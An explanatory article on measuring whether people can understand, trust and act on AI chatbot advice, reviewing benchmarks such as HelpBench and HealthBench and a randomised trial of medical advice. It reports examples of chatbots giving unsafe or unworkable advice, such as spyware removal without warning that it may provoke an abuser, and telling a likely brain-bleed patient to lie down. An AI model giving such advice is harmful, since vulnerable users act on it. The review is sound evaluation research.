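# Beyond correct answers: measuring whether people can understand and act on AI advice

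## What makes advice useful to the person who asked

People ask AI chatbots what to do about a rash, a debt, a landlord or a hacked account. Much of the research on the answers has focused on whether they are correct, but correct advice does not help someone who cannot understand it, does not want to follow it or cannot carry it out. Researchers have therefore begun to measure understanding, willingness and ability to act separately from correctness, using methods borrowed largely from patient education, plain-language writing and computer security.

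Suppose a person writes that someone seems to be reading their email. A good stock answer is to choose a new, strong password and turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at each login, often a code sent to a phone. The US Federal Trade Commission's *What Is Stalkerware?*, guidance on apps that secretly monitor a phone, recommends both.

Suppose three people are advised to change their email password and turn on two-factor authentication. The first has never heard of two-factor authentication, looks for it in the settings and gives up. The second understands the advice but doesn't see why an inbox full of shop receipts needs protecting, and does nothing. The third shares a phone with a partner they are afraid of, who will see the code arrive and notice that the old password no longer works. The FTC warns that protective steps can alert an abuser, who may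 become more violent on suspecting that the victim is cutting off access. It advises people in that position to talk to a domestic violence advocate first, using a different device.

### Five properties that can fail separately

Advice is accurate if it is true and fits the question. Accuracy can be the only quality that a piece of advice lacks. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), experts checked chatbot answers to people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. The experts found 21 cases where a chatbot recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against spyware, account hijacking or online harassment. A VPN is easy to explain and install, but it does nothing about spyware already on the phone.

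It is less obvious how much of the user's situation an answer must take into account to be accurate. The same experts marked down 19 recommendations to secure the home Wi-Fi in cases where the abuser evidently lived in the home. Securing the Wi-Fi is sound advice for most households, but it does little against someone who already knows the password. These answers were inaccurate because the living arrangement was plain from the question. If the user had never mentioned it, the same answer would have been accurate, and the problem would have emerged when they tried to act on it.

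Advice is comprehensible if the intended reader can work out what it is and what they would need to do to follow it. This depends on the reader as well as the text, so an answer that is clear to a network engineer may confuse the engineer's father. Length can make advice hard to understand, as can difficult words. Some of the 114 abuse survivors whom Prakash and colleagues surveyed described chatbot answers as "overwhelmingly long", and a reader can understand every sentence of a long answer and still not know which step to take first.

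Willingness to act is whether readers are motivated to follow advice once they understand it. People decline good advice because they distrust its source, think the danger is remote, or care more about something else. More willingness is not always better, because readers may have relevant information that the chatbot lacks, and those who would follow any advice can be harmed when it is wrong.

Advice is actionable if the reader can carry it out with the skills, money, time and safety they have. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) found answers that were not actionable in *HelpBench*, a test of AI models on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security that began as Reddit posts. One answer to a person with a suspected virus was to get rid of the device. Another, to someone who wanted more privacy in their payment apps, was to open an account at a different bank. Both might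 work, but they require money and effort that many people could not spare, and simpler remedies were available.

User benefit is how much better off the advice leaves a person than whatever they would otherwise have used. The benefit can be nil even when every earlier step goes right. For example, a person may change their password promptly and correctly, but the intruder was reading their email on an old tablet that never logged out. Or the advice may solve the problem, but a call to the email provider would have produced the same advice ten minutes later.

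### A chain of probabilities

The first four properties, and then the effect of acting, form a sequence in which each step depends on the ones before it. The chance that a piece of advice succeeds by this route is

P(success) = P(right) × P(understood | right) × P(willing | right, understood) × P(able | right, understood, willing) × P(good effect | all of these)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the third factor is the share of people willing to follow the advice, counting only those who received right advice and understood it.

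Suppose the five factors are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. Of 1,000 people who ask, 900 get right advice, 720 of them understand it, 504 are willing to follow it, about 353 are able to, and about 318 benefit from it. The product of the factors is about 0.32, whereas an evaluation of accuracy alone would have reported 90%.

The same figures suggest where improvement might help most. Making every answer correct would raise the product only to 0.35, while raising either willingness or ability from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.41. Real values could reverse that order, which is a reason to measure them.

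Medicine has had a version of this model for some time. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe the path from research to healthier patients as a "leaky pipe" with seven steps. The clinician must be aware of the research, accept it, apply it to the right patients, feel able to deliver the treatment and remember to prescribe it. The patient must then agree to the treatment and adhere to it. If nine in ten cases got through each step, fewer than half would get through all seven. Scott and Glasziou put average patient adherence to appropriate care at no more than 50%. That figure doesn't separate patients who are unwilling to follow treatment from those who are unable to. A patient who stops taking tablets may dislike them or may be unable to pay for them, and these problems need different remedies.

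A clinician is in charge of five of the pipe's seven steps. A person alone with a chatbot has to do much of that work themselves, including judging whether a general recommendation applies to their case.

The chain has only two outcomes, success and no success, so it leaves out harm. In the *HelpBench* test, Meiklejohn and colleagues found that most models' answers to a question about removing spyware contained technical instructions but no mention that sudden removal could set off physical violence. Giving each outcome a value accounts for such harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is worth 10 points and happens to 32% of users, while 5% suffer a harm worth minus 50 points. The average is 3.2 minus 2.5, or 0.7 points. If the same people would have averaged 2 points by calling a helpline, the chatbot's user benefit is minus 1.3 points, even though the chain still comes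 to 0.32.

Harm also changes what counts as an improvement. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 people receive wrong advice. Clearer and more persuasive writing helps the other 900 but makes these 100 more likely to do the wrong thing.

The chain is also too strict, because someone may understand one item in a list of eight, do only that, and get most of the benefit. A frightened person who doesn't understand the advice about spyware but borrows a friend's phone to call an advocate has probably taken the most valuable step on the list. The order of the steps is a simplification too, since people often lose interest in advice as soon as they suspect they can't afford it, and a confused reader can ask the chatbot to explain again. The chain works best as a guide to where advice may be failing, and its product is only a rough figure.

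### Where the distinctions come from

Writers of official documents faced this problem well before chatbots existed. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for them, ISO 24495-1, *Plain language*. It defines plain language as communication in which wording, structure and design are so clear that the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand what they find and use that information. ISO explicitly prefers to judge a document by how well readers manage with it rather than by "mechanical measures such as readability formulas", which estimate difficulty from features of the text. The standard also distinguishes plain language, which is for a general audience, from easy language, which is for people who have difficulty with reading comprehension because of a health condition, limited fluency or another cause.

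The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* lists four principles: a document should be relevant, findable, understandable and usable. "Understandable" corresponds closely to comprehensibility, and "usable" overlaps with actionability. None of the four covers whether the content is true or whether the reader wants to follow it. That is reasonable for a tax form, since the tax office presumably knows its own rules and the taxpayer has little choice. But a chatbot's advice may be false, and the user may not want to follow it.

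Patient education contributed the practice of testing people after they receive advice. *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center of AI Health* (Ayre, Shao and Dunn, 2026) cites pooled results from emergency departments, where only 47% of patients correctly recalled spoken discharge advice and 58% correctly recalled written advice. People can recall advice without understanding it, but they can't follow an instruction they have forgotten and have no copy of. Health educators also have a checklist, the PEMAT, for assessing how easy patient materials are to understand and act on. Even so, Ayre and colleagues find that research on AI for patient communication has concentrated on accuracy and safety, with few evaluations of whether the material suits people's health literacy.

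Security researchers drew the same distinction, starting from the adviser's side. Experts produce large amounts of sound security advice that ordinary users ignore or cannot apply, and a 2020 study of security advice on the web by Elissa Redmiles and colleagues treated actionability as one measure of its quality. Prakash and colleagues adopted that measure for their study of abuse. They had started with accuracy and completeness, and added safety when trial ratings showed that those two measures missed the risk to a person following the answer. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a page from the same research group, gives evaluators one question: "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" The question is good, but it leaves out the many users who never follow the advice.

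### How well adults read and calculate

Whether advice is understandable depends on who is reading it. The OECD's international Survey of Adult Skills defines literacy as the ability to find, understand, evaluate and reflect on written texts in order to achieve one's goals and take part in society. Numeracy is the ability to use and reason about mathematical information in everyday situations. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use information and services when making decisions about health, and a person who enjoys reading novels can still lack the health literacy to understand a discharge letter.

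OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports the latest survey, which covered people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average across the participating OECD members, 26% scored at or below Level 1 in literacy and 25% in numeracy. Readers at Level 1 in literacy can handle a single page of up to a few hundred words if it contains little distracting information and the question points fairly directly to the answer. The 9% below that level work mainly with single sentences and very short paragraphs. Many of these readers probably couldn't follow an answer that lists a dozen measures with an exception to each, even if the words were familiar.

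The group is larger if it includes everyone who is weak in either skill. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, from July 2026, puts it at 31% of adults, ranging from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile, with 24% in England and 37% in the United States. These adults typically struggle to understand simple instructions or fill out basic forms, which a lot of advice requires people to do.

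The figures need care when the adviser is a chatbot. About 1.6 of the 31 percentage points come from people who could not take the full survey because of a language barrier, so the OECD estimated their scores from their background. Nearly a third of that group had education beyond secondary school. Some of them may read very well in their first language, and a chatbot can often answer in it.

Workers in the low-skill group also earn on average about 5 dollars an hour less than those with medium skills, so the people who have most trouble understanding advice may well have the least money to act on it. This overlap would affect how many users can both understand and act on an answer. Suppose one study finds that 80% of users understand an answer, and a separate study finds that 70% have the means to carry it out. If the two were unrelated, 56% of users would manage both. If the same people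 have both difficulties, the share could be as high as 70%, but then a fifth of all users would fail on both counts, and simpler wording alone would not help them. Researchers can't tell from the two averages how much the difficulties overlap.

### Four ways to evaluate an answer

On a rating scale, a person grades an answer, for example from 1 for "very unclear" to 5 for "very clear". A rubric is a list of criteria with points that experts write in advance and use to score an answer. A model judge is a language model that does the scoring instead of the experts. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to receive either the advice or something else, then compare what happens to the two groups.

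These methods measure different parts of the chain. Using rubrics and a model judge, Meiklejohn and colleagues scored 40,500 answers from 18 models, which no panel of experts could do in reasonable time, but the scores describe the text of an answer, not how readers understood it. Ratings from intended readers show how clear or feasible the advice seems to them, but people can be mistaken about both. A trial can measure the benefit because the second group shows what would have happened without the advice. However, trials are slow, and the model that gave the advice may no longer be in use when the results are ready.

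## How expert rubrics score facts and delivery

The simplest way to check an answer is to have an expert read it. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* with 900 GPT-4 answers to everyday questions about computer security. The work took five researchers six months. A rubric also takes time to write, but a model judge can then apply it to any number of answers.

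### Rating 900 answers by hand

Prakash and colleagues took most of their questions from the help pages of government agencies, universities, banks and security companies. They rated each answer for accuracy, thoroughness and relevance on three-point scales, and recorded whether it was direct, meaning that its opening words responded to the question. Four of them first rated the same 72 answers to check their agreement. They always agreed on relevance. For the other three measures, they calculated Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.76 for directness, 0.73 for accuracy and 0.63 for thoroughness, so even experts with a shared codebook had some trouble agreeing on whether an answer had left something out.

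Of GPT-4's 900 answers, 73% were fully accurate, 68% were thorough, 98% were relevant and 83% were direct. Only 415, or 46%, had all four qualities.

Only 57% of answers to how-to questions were thorough, compared with 72% of answers to factual ones. The team then looked at how Gemini and Llama handled questions that GPT-4 had answered poorly, and found the same kinds of error. The most common was wrong or incomplete directions through menus, with 169 instances across the three models. Gemini, for example, directed Safari users to a "Preferences" item that the browser no longer had. All these models are now long out of date, and getting the same figures for their successors would require a new round of ratings.

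The standard for thoroughness also favoured long answers, since a top-rated answer had to cover everything in the authoritative sources for that question. Yet the same researchers complained of "LLM-splaining", their word for opening with definitions and other material the user had not asked for. Later benchmarks have the same difficulty because experts want answers to be short but include everything important.

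### How a *HelpBench* rubric is made

Meiklejohn and colleagues started from three million Reddit posts about digital privacy, safety and security, written between 2021 and 2024. They sampled 100 posts from each of nine topics, including scams, harassment and hacked accounts, and aimed to keep 50 per topic. Two researchers had to approve every post. They excluded posts that only vented or sought emotional support, and those with too little context to answer in a single reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the remaining posts to protect the writers' privacy and make them sound like messages to a chatbot, and the researchers corrected the reworded posts by hand.

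For each question, one expert wrote criteria about the facts and could start from a draft by Gemini. A second expert checked the criteria and often changed them extensively. Each criterion is worth 1, 2, 3 or 5 points. Positive criteria describe what an answer should contain, and negative criteria describe mistakes it should avoid.

The factual criteria are particular to each question, but every rubric also includes the same six criteria about delivery. In a worked example that the researchers published, they carry these points:

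| Delivery criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The most important information is at the beginning | +3 |
| The answer gives more information than the question warrants | −2 |
| The answer gives more action items than the question warrants | −3 |
| The writing is unprofessional, with slang, exclamations or all caps | −1 |
| The language is overly imperative ("you MUST do this") | −2 |
| The answer overstates how effective or ineffective an approach is | −2 |

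The model judge receives detailed instructions for the two criteria on excess. An answer gives too much information if it contains "laundry lists" of options, speculates at length about what happened or keeps repeating itself. It gives too many action items if the whole list would take too long to complete, even when each step is useful. The instructions give the example of a reply that tells a harassed person to collect evidence, block the accounts, report them to several platforms, call the police, find a lawyer and contact support organisations.

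Most of this concerns comprehensibility. The rule about time-consuming lists also partly concerns actionability, but no common criterion measures whether the user can afford to follow the advice.

### Working out a score

One *HelpBench* question is about Tor, a network that hides what people do online, and its "bridges", which are unlisted entry points. The user asks why a bridge conceals the use of Tor, given that a government could presumably find the bridges too. The rubric has five factual criteria:

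- A comprehensive list of bridges is slow or difficult to obtain (+5).
- "Pluggable transports", tools that change how the traffic looks, disguise the use of Tor (+5).
- Governments can obtain and block bridges (+3).
- Governments can easily block all bridge connections (−3).
- Bridges do not conceal the use of Tor (−5).

An answer earns points for including the first three statements and for avoiding the last two, so the maximum is 21. Suppose an answer explains that a full list is hard to get and that governments can block the bridges they find, but doesn't mention pluggable transports. If it makes neither mistake, it earns 5 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 16 points, or 76%.

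Adding the 13 delivery points from the worked example would raise the maximum to 34. The same answer would then score 29/34 (85%) with perfect delivery and 16/34 (47%) with every delivery fault.

The rubric gives points for avoiding mistakes, so a blank page would get 8 of the 21 factual points and 18 of the 34 points overall, or 53%. A score of 65%, below which Meiklejohn and colleagues class an answer as poor, is only 12 percentage points higher.

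In the paper's worked example, a user describes moving sensitive files into an encrypted vault and then shredding the vault, and asks whether all this is necessary. The method is flawed because moving a file into the vault leaves a deleted copy outside it, which recovery software may find. The sample answer missed this and called the method "thorough". It scored 24 out of 43, or 56%, while a blank answer would have scored 42%.

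Three of those 24 points were for putting the most important information first. Under the judging rules, an answer also earns these points if its opening contains the most serious error. Scoring delivery separately from accuracy is sensible, but the total adds the two together. An answer that opens with a dangerous mistake therefore scores higher than one that makes the same mistake in its sixth paragraph, where fewer readers might see it.

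### Results for 18 models

Meiklejohn and colleagues asked each model every question five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, and its scores matched the experts' more closely on facts than on delivery. The average score was 82%, and GPT 5.0 scored highest, at 87%. Models did best on scams (88%) and worst on tools for blocking, reporting and removing content (77%). Newer versions rarely scored much higher than older ones.

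Overall, 14% of answers scored below 65%, ranging from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3. On 7% of questions, each of the 18 models averaged below 65%.

The separate results for facts and delivery are more informative than the totals. Higher is better in the first and third numeric columns below, and lower is better in the other two.

| Model | Facts included | Factual mistakes made | Main point first | Delivery faults |
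|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.0 | 85% | 7% | 82% | 14% |
| GPT 4.1 | 85% | 8% | 75% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 8% | 80% | 13% |
| Grok 4 | 89% | 9% | 84% | 34% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 83% | 11% | 86% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 | 83% | 12% | 92% | 86% |

GPT 5.0 had the best total and was among the models with the fewest mistakes of either kind, but every other model except GPT 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the main point first more often. GPT 4.1 included as many of the required facts as GPT 5.0 but failed to lead with the main point in a quarter of its answers. Grok 4 included the most facts but had more than twice GPT 5.0's rate of delivery faults.

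DeepSeek 3.2 and Qwen 3 had nearly the same factual results, but DeepSeek 3.2 scored 80% overall and Qwen 3 about 67%, almost entirely because of delivery. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the low-scoring answers as incorrect or even harmful, and they give plenty of examples that were. But an accurate answer can also fail. A reply to the Tor question with every fact right and every delivery fault would score 21/34, or 62%. So the fact that 14% of answers fell below the line isn't enough to tell how many were wrong and how many were accurate but long and bossy.

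The researchers found some faults in the poor answers that are hard to class as either fact or delivery. Most models answered a calm, hypothetical question about harassment in alarmed language, in one case "absolutely horrifying and traumatic". Some guessed at other people's motives, for instance when a user asked why somebody had blocked them. One answer gave the name and email address of the platform's "VP of Global Operations" to a user who had lost an account.

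Meiklejohn and colleagues correctly object that this last suggestion could not work for everyone, but it might well work for the one person who asked. They also count it as a failure when a model helps someone get around a ban. Seven of the eight researchers work at Google, which runs platforms of this kind, and a panel of people who had lost their accounts might have listed different failures.

The researchers accept part of this, noting that experts and non-experts may disagree about which tone, structure and delivery are helpful. They suggest testing with users to learn how much each delivery criterion matters. Until someone does that, the 3 points awarded for a good opening and the 3 deducted for an overlong to-do list are educated guesses.

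### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies the same general method to medicine. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria. For most of its 5,000 conversations, physicians listed types of situation and a language model wrote the dialogue.

Each criterion belongs to one of five "axes": accuracy, completeness, instruction following, communication quality and context awareness. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who used the benchmark to test their own company's product, explain the last two in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. Communication quality is whether an answer is clear, well structured and suitably technical for the intended user. Context awareness is whether it accounts for details such as the user's role and region, and asks for clarification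 when necessary. Context awareness therefore covers part of what makes advice actionable, since a treatment that is routine in one country may be unobtainable in another.

No axis has a fixed weight. Physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, so the influence of communication depends on how many criteria they wrote about it and how many points each carries. The points can be hard to justify. Reviewers for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, questioned the evidence for a criterion that gives 5 points for listing electrolyte imbalance among the causes of leg cramps and another that deducts 7 for advice to apply cold. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark built from clinical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for ranking one element above another.

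HealthBench also uses a different scoring rule, in which mistakes subtract points, the denominator contains only the positive points, and a negative total counts as zero. Under this rule, the answer about Tor would get 8/13 for its facts, or 62%, compared with 76% on *HelpBench*. If it also stated that bridges do not conceal the use of Tor, it would get 3/13, or 23%, compared with 52% on *HelpBench*. A blank answer would score zero on HealthBench. An 82% on one benchmark and a 58% on the other are therefore weak evidence that models are better at security than at medicine.

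In both systems, points gained on some criteria make up for points lost on others. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, is stricter and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. But an answer could still pass while failing every communication criterion if it met enough of the others.

Length also distorts these scores because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy positive criteria, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. This adjustment can change the ranking. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters, while GPT-6 Astra's averaged 1,760. GPT-5.5 led by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment, but Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5 after it.

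A flat deduction can't distinguish a useful extra paragraph from padding, and criteria in the same rubric sometimes conflict over whether to reward extra material. *JHealthBench-L* reports a rubric for a 50-year-old's question about screening in which two criteria gave 7 points each for adding other screenings and general lifestyle advice, while four others penalised straying from the question.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a score of 53.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the version for users without a paid plan, which is a little lower than Astra's score. Neither document reports a separate score for communication or context awareness, although OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists "understandable" answers as part of progress in health.

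OpenAI now thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", above which differences between scores mostly reflect inconsistent scoring. It recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking the best models. Astra scores 64.7 on that benchmark. Physicians' written answers scored 43.7 at the launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. But HealthBench Professional's tasks are for clinicians, and an answer that suits a cardiologist may be useless to a patient, so progress on it is weak evidence that patients are getting clearer advice.

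### Do the questions resemble what people ask?

A rubric score also depends on the mix of questions. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 14,727 English prompts about security and privacy in WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million real chatbot conversations. The largest of the paper's nine categories, network and system security, had 4,847 prompts. Online harassment and safety had 336, about 2% of the total, and disputes over platforms' rules had 377. In *HelpBench*, the nearest equivalents, harassment and platform actions, each make up 11% of the questions.

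Many of the real prompts did not ask for advice. People pasted in exam questions, asked for code, tried to extract secrets from the chatbot or wanted help with an attack. The researchers read 1,659 prompts to collect 270 that sought advice, about one in six, though this is not an exact rate because they needed 30 from each category. Other people wanted the chatbot to do the job for them, as in "Write a detailed appeal to Google to unblock my account". That user needs a letter that works, and a rubric for advice would miss most of what matters in one.

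Some of the real prompts were also very short. One read, in full, "Is Temu the shopping app safe?", whereas *HelpBench* questions had to contain enough context for a full reply. But when Kim and colleagues inspected 171 security prompts in their original conversations, only 10 depended on earlier messages. Testing one message at a time may be less artificial than it looks, at least for security prompts.

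The 82% is an average over topics that the researchers weighted equally, so it does not estimate how often an ordinary user gets a good answer. *HelpBench* can still be a reasonable set of questions. WildChat collected its conversations through a website for AI enthusiasts, who probably ask more about networks and less about stalkers than the public does. Harassment should also make up more than 2% of a benchmark if mistakes about it do more damage.

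Kim and colleagues also tested five models on the 270 requests for advice, asking each question ten times. They scored the answers with checklists that two language models drafted and two researchers edited. GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7 out of 10 on 98% of the questions, and Llama 4 did so on 47%.

A model could score highly and still give different advice when asked the same question again. When asked whether HTTPS (the encrypted connection that browsers mark with a padlock) makes a website safe, Claude Opus 4.7 said in one run that HTTPS guarantees two things and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or more. Llama 4, the weakest model, was the most consistent. A person who asks again because the first answer was confusing may end up more confused, and scoring each answer separately will not detect this problem.

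### What rubrics miss

Experts can write criteria only for mistakes they foresee. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by planting a single medical error in otherwise unchanged answers. The errors included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and false reassurance. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the altered HealthBench answers, and in 80% of the reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

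The researchers then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric. The most common result was a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, the original beat the altered version about 60% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% by chance. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance. It has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench, so its criteria are less likely to cover the altered fact. Rubrics often caught advice to wait when the patient needed care, an error that physicians expect and write criteria for. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, even though the clinicians agreed that these were serious.

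These were planted errors, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch. Farrow and colleagues also tried a check that searched the web for evidence on each claim. It flagged most of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and the researchers could not say how many of those were false alarms.

Even with more criteria and better fact-checking, these rubrics would not test whether the person who asked can understand the answer and act on it. An answer to the Tor question earns 5 points for stating that pluggable transports disguise the traffic, whether or not the user knows what a transport is. None of the six delivery criteria requires an explanation. HealthBench has criteria for suitable vocabulary, but a physician decides what is suitable, a language model checks whether the answer qualifies, and no one asks a patient what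 they would do after reading it.

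## What is lost in conversation between the user and the model

Benchmark questions, including those in *HelpBench*, usually contain everything a model needs to answer them. Someone with a real problem has to guess which details to include and then decide which parts of the answer apply. A model that would answer correctly if it had all the relevant details may therefore still leave the user with the wrong idea.

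Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured these losses in a randomised trial of medical advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical advice for patients, cites a survey by KFF, a US health-policy organisation, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to decide whether they needed a doctor.

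### Ten cases and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each until they all agreed on the right choice of care from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case. The cases also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

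Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use any source they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Participants completed up to two cases each, giving 600 responses per group.

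Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care, and explained the choice by naming all the conditions they considered relevant. The explanation counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, even if it also included wrong ones.

### Where the right answer went missing

The researchers also gave the models the full text of each case and asked them the same questions. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants then reported such a condition in under 34.5% of cases.

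| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, mentioned in conversation | Right choice of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Out of 100 typical cases, the models could have named a relevant condition in 95 and named one during the conversation in about 69, but participants wrote one down in no more than 34. So at most about half of the people who saw a relevant condition reported it. The true share is lower if some participants who answered correctly recognised the condition without help.

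The models' ranking also depended on what was measured. Llama 3 did best alone and Command R+ did worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The margins of error overlap, so these differences may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that the model that did best alone was the most useful to users.

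The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34.5% of chatbot users named one, about 48% of the control group did.

The gap was smaller for choice of care, where the models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases and participants who used them did so in under 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Random guessing would have been correct 20% of the time. The models' own accuracy was a large part of the problem here, since about 44% of choices would have been wrong even if participants had always adopted the model's choice. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

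In a summary on their institute's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That is fair for naming conditions but too strong for choosing care, where people did about equally well with or without a model. The result on choosing care is arguably more important, because a person who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know what is wrong with them.

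Participants did not seem to notice that the chatbots were no help. The GPT-4o group was more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though it was no better at choosing care and named fewer relevant conditions.

### Two breakdowns

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones case did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

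The second breakdown came after the models had answered. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were barely able to tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones.

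Some of this loss may come from the way the researchers asked the question. Participants weren't penalized for listing wrong conditions, so anyone who copied out every suggestion would have scored whenever the model mentioned a relevant condition. Most people, though, give only the most likely reason for a decision, so some participants may have taken in the right condition without writing it down. But the control group answered the same question under the same rule and still did better.

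It is also hard to tell whether participants misunderstood the right suggestion, which would be a failure of comprehensibility, or did not believe it, which would be a matter of willingness to act. The transcripts and comments hint at both trust and suspicion. One participant relied on a suggestion because "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another held back a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestion.

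The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it wrote mainly about a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a participant in Britain part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Users could sometimes recover from such errors. In a case of renal colic, the pain that kidney stones typically cause, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

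In the most alarming example, two people with the same case, a bleed on the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person was advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists very different answers to slightly different questions as one of three challenges that the trial revealed. In this case, the small change in wording was medically important, because sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. That doesn't excuse the first answer, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for the case. GPT-4o had enough information to recognise an emergency, and if in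 doubt it could have asked how the headache started.

### Exam questions and simulated users

Testing 1,298 people is slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two quicker tests would give the same result. For the first, they took 236 questions about the conditions in their cases from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. But a model's exam score on a topic had little relation to how well its users did on the matching case. In several instances, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20% on the case. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options, so it tests neither of the steps at which participants failed.

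For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o the text of a case and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, to use everyday words and not to invent symptoms. GPT-4o then consulted one of the three models and answered the two questions. In 300 such conversations, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3%, well above the human results.

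A test that is too easy can still be useful if it shows which cases are harder. To check this, the researchers fitted a line for each model that predicted people's scores on the ten cases from the simulated users' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that people tended to score 10 points higher on cases where simulated users scored 10 points higher, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated users' scores did not help predict people's scores.

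| Model | Slope for choice of care | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation was weakly informative about choice of care, and only GPT-4o's slope was clearly above zero. The slopes probably make the simulation look a little worse than it was. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the simulated users either all chose the right care or all chose the wrong care. Human scores were less extreme, which alone would pull the slope below 1, even if people and simulated users found the same cases difficult.

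That can't explain the slopes for relevant conditions, which were all zero or slightly negative. With only ten cases per model, the margins of error are wide, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But on this evidence, a developer using the simulation to find the cases in which people would miss the right condition would do no better than by guessing. The simulation used one simple prompt from 2024, and a simulated user that forgets symptoms and doubts the answers might do better.

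### Role-play, paid participants and old models

Nobody in the trial was ill. Bean and colleagues used written cases to limit the risk to participants, and acknowledge that this left out the stress of a real emergency. A person with real abdominal pain can press on the area and answer questions that a written case doesn't cover, and has good reason to keep asking. But real patients may be frightened, and they don't have a written summary of their symptoms to copy from.

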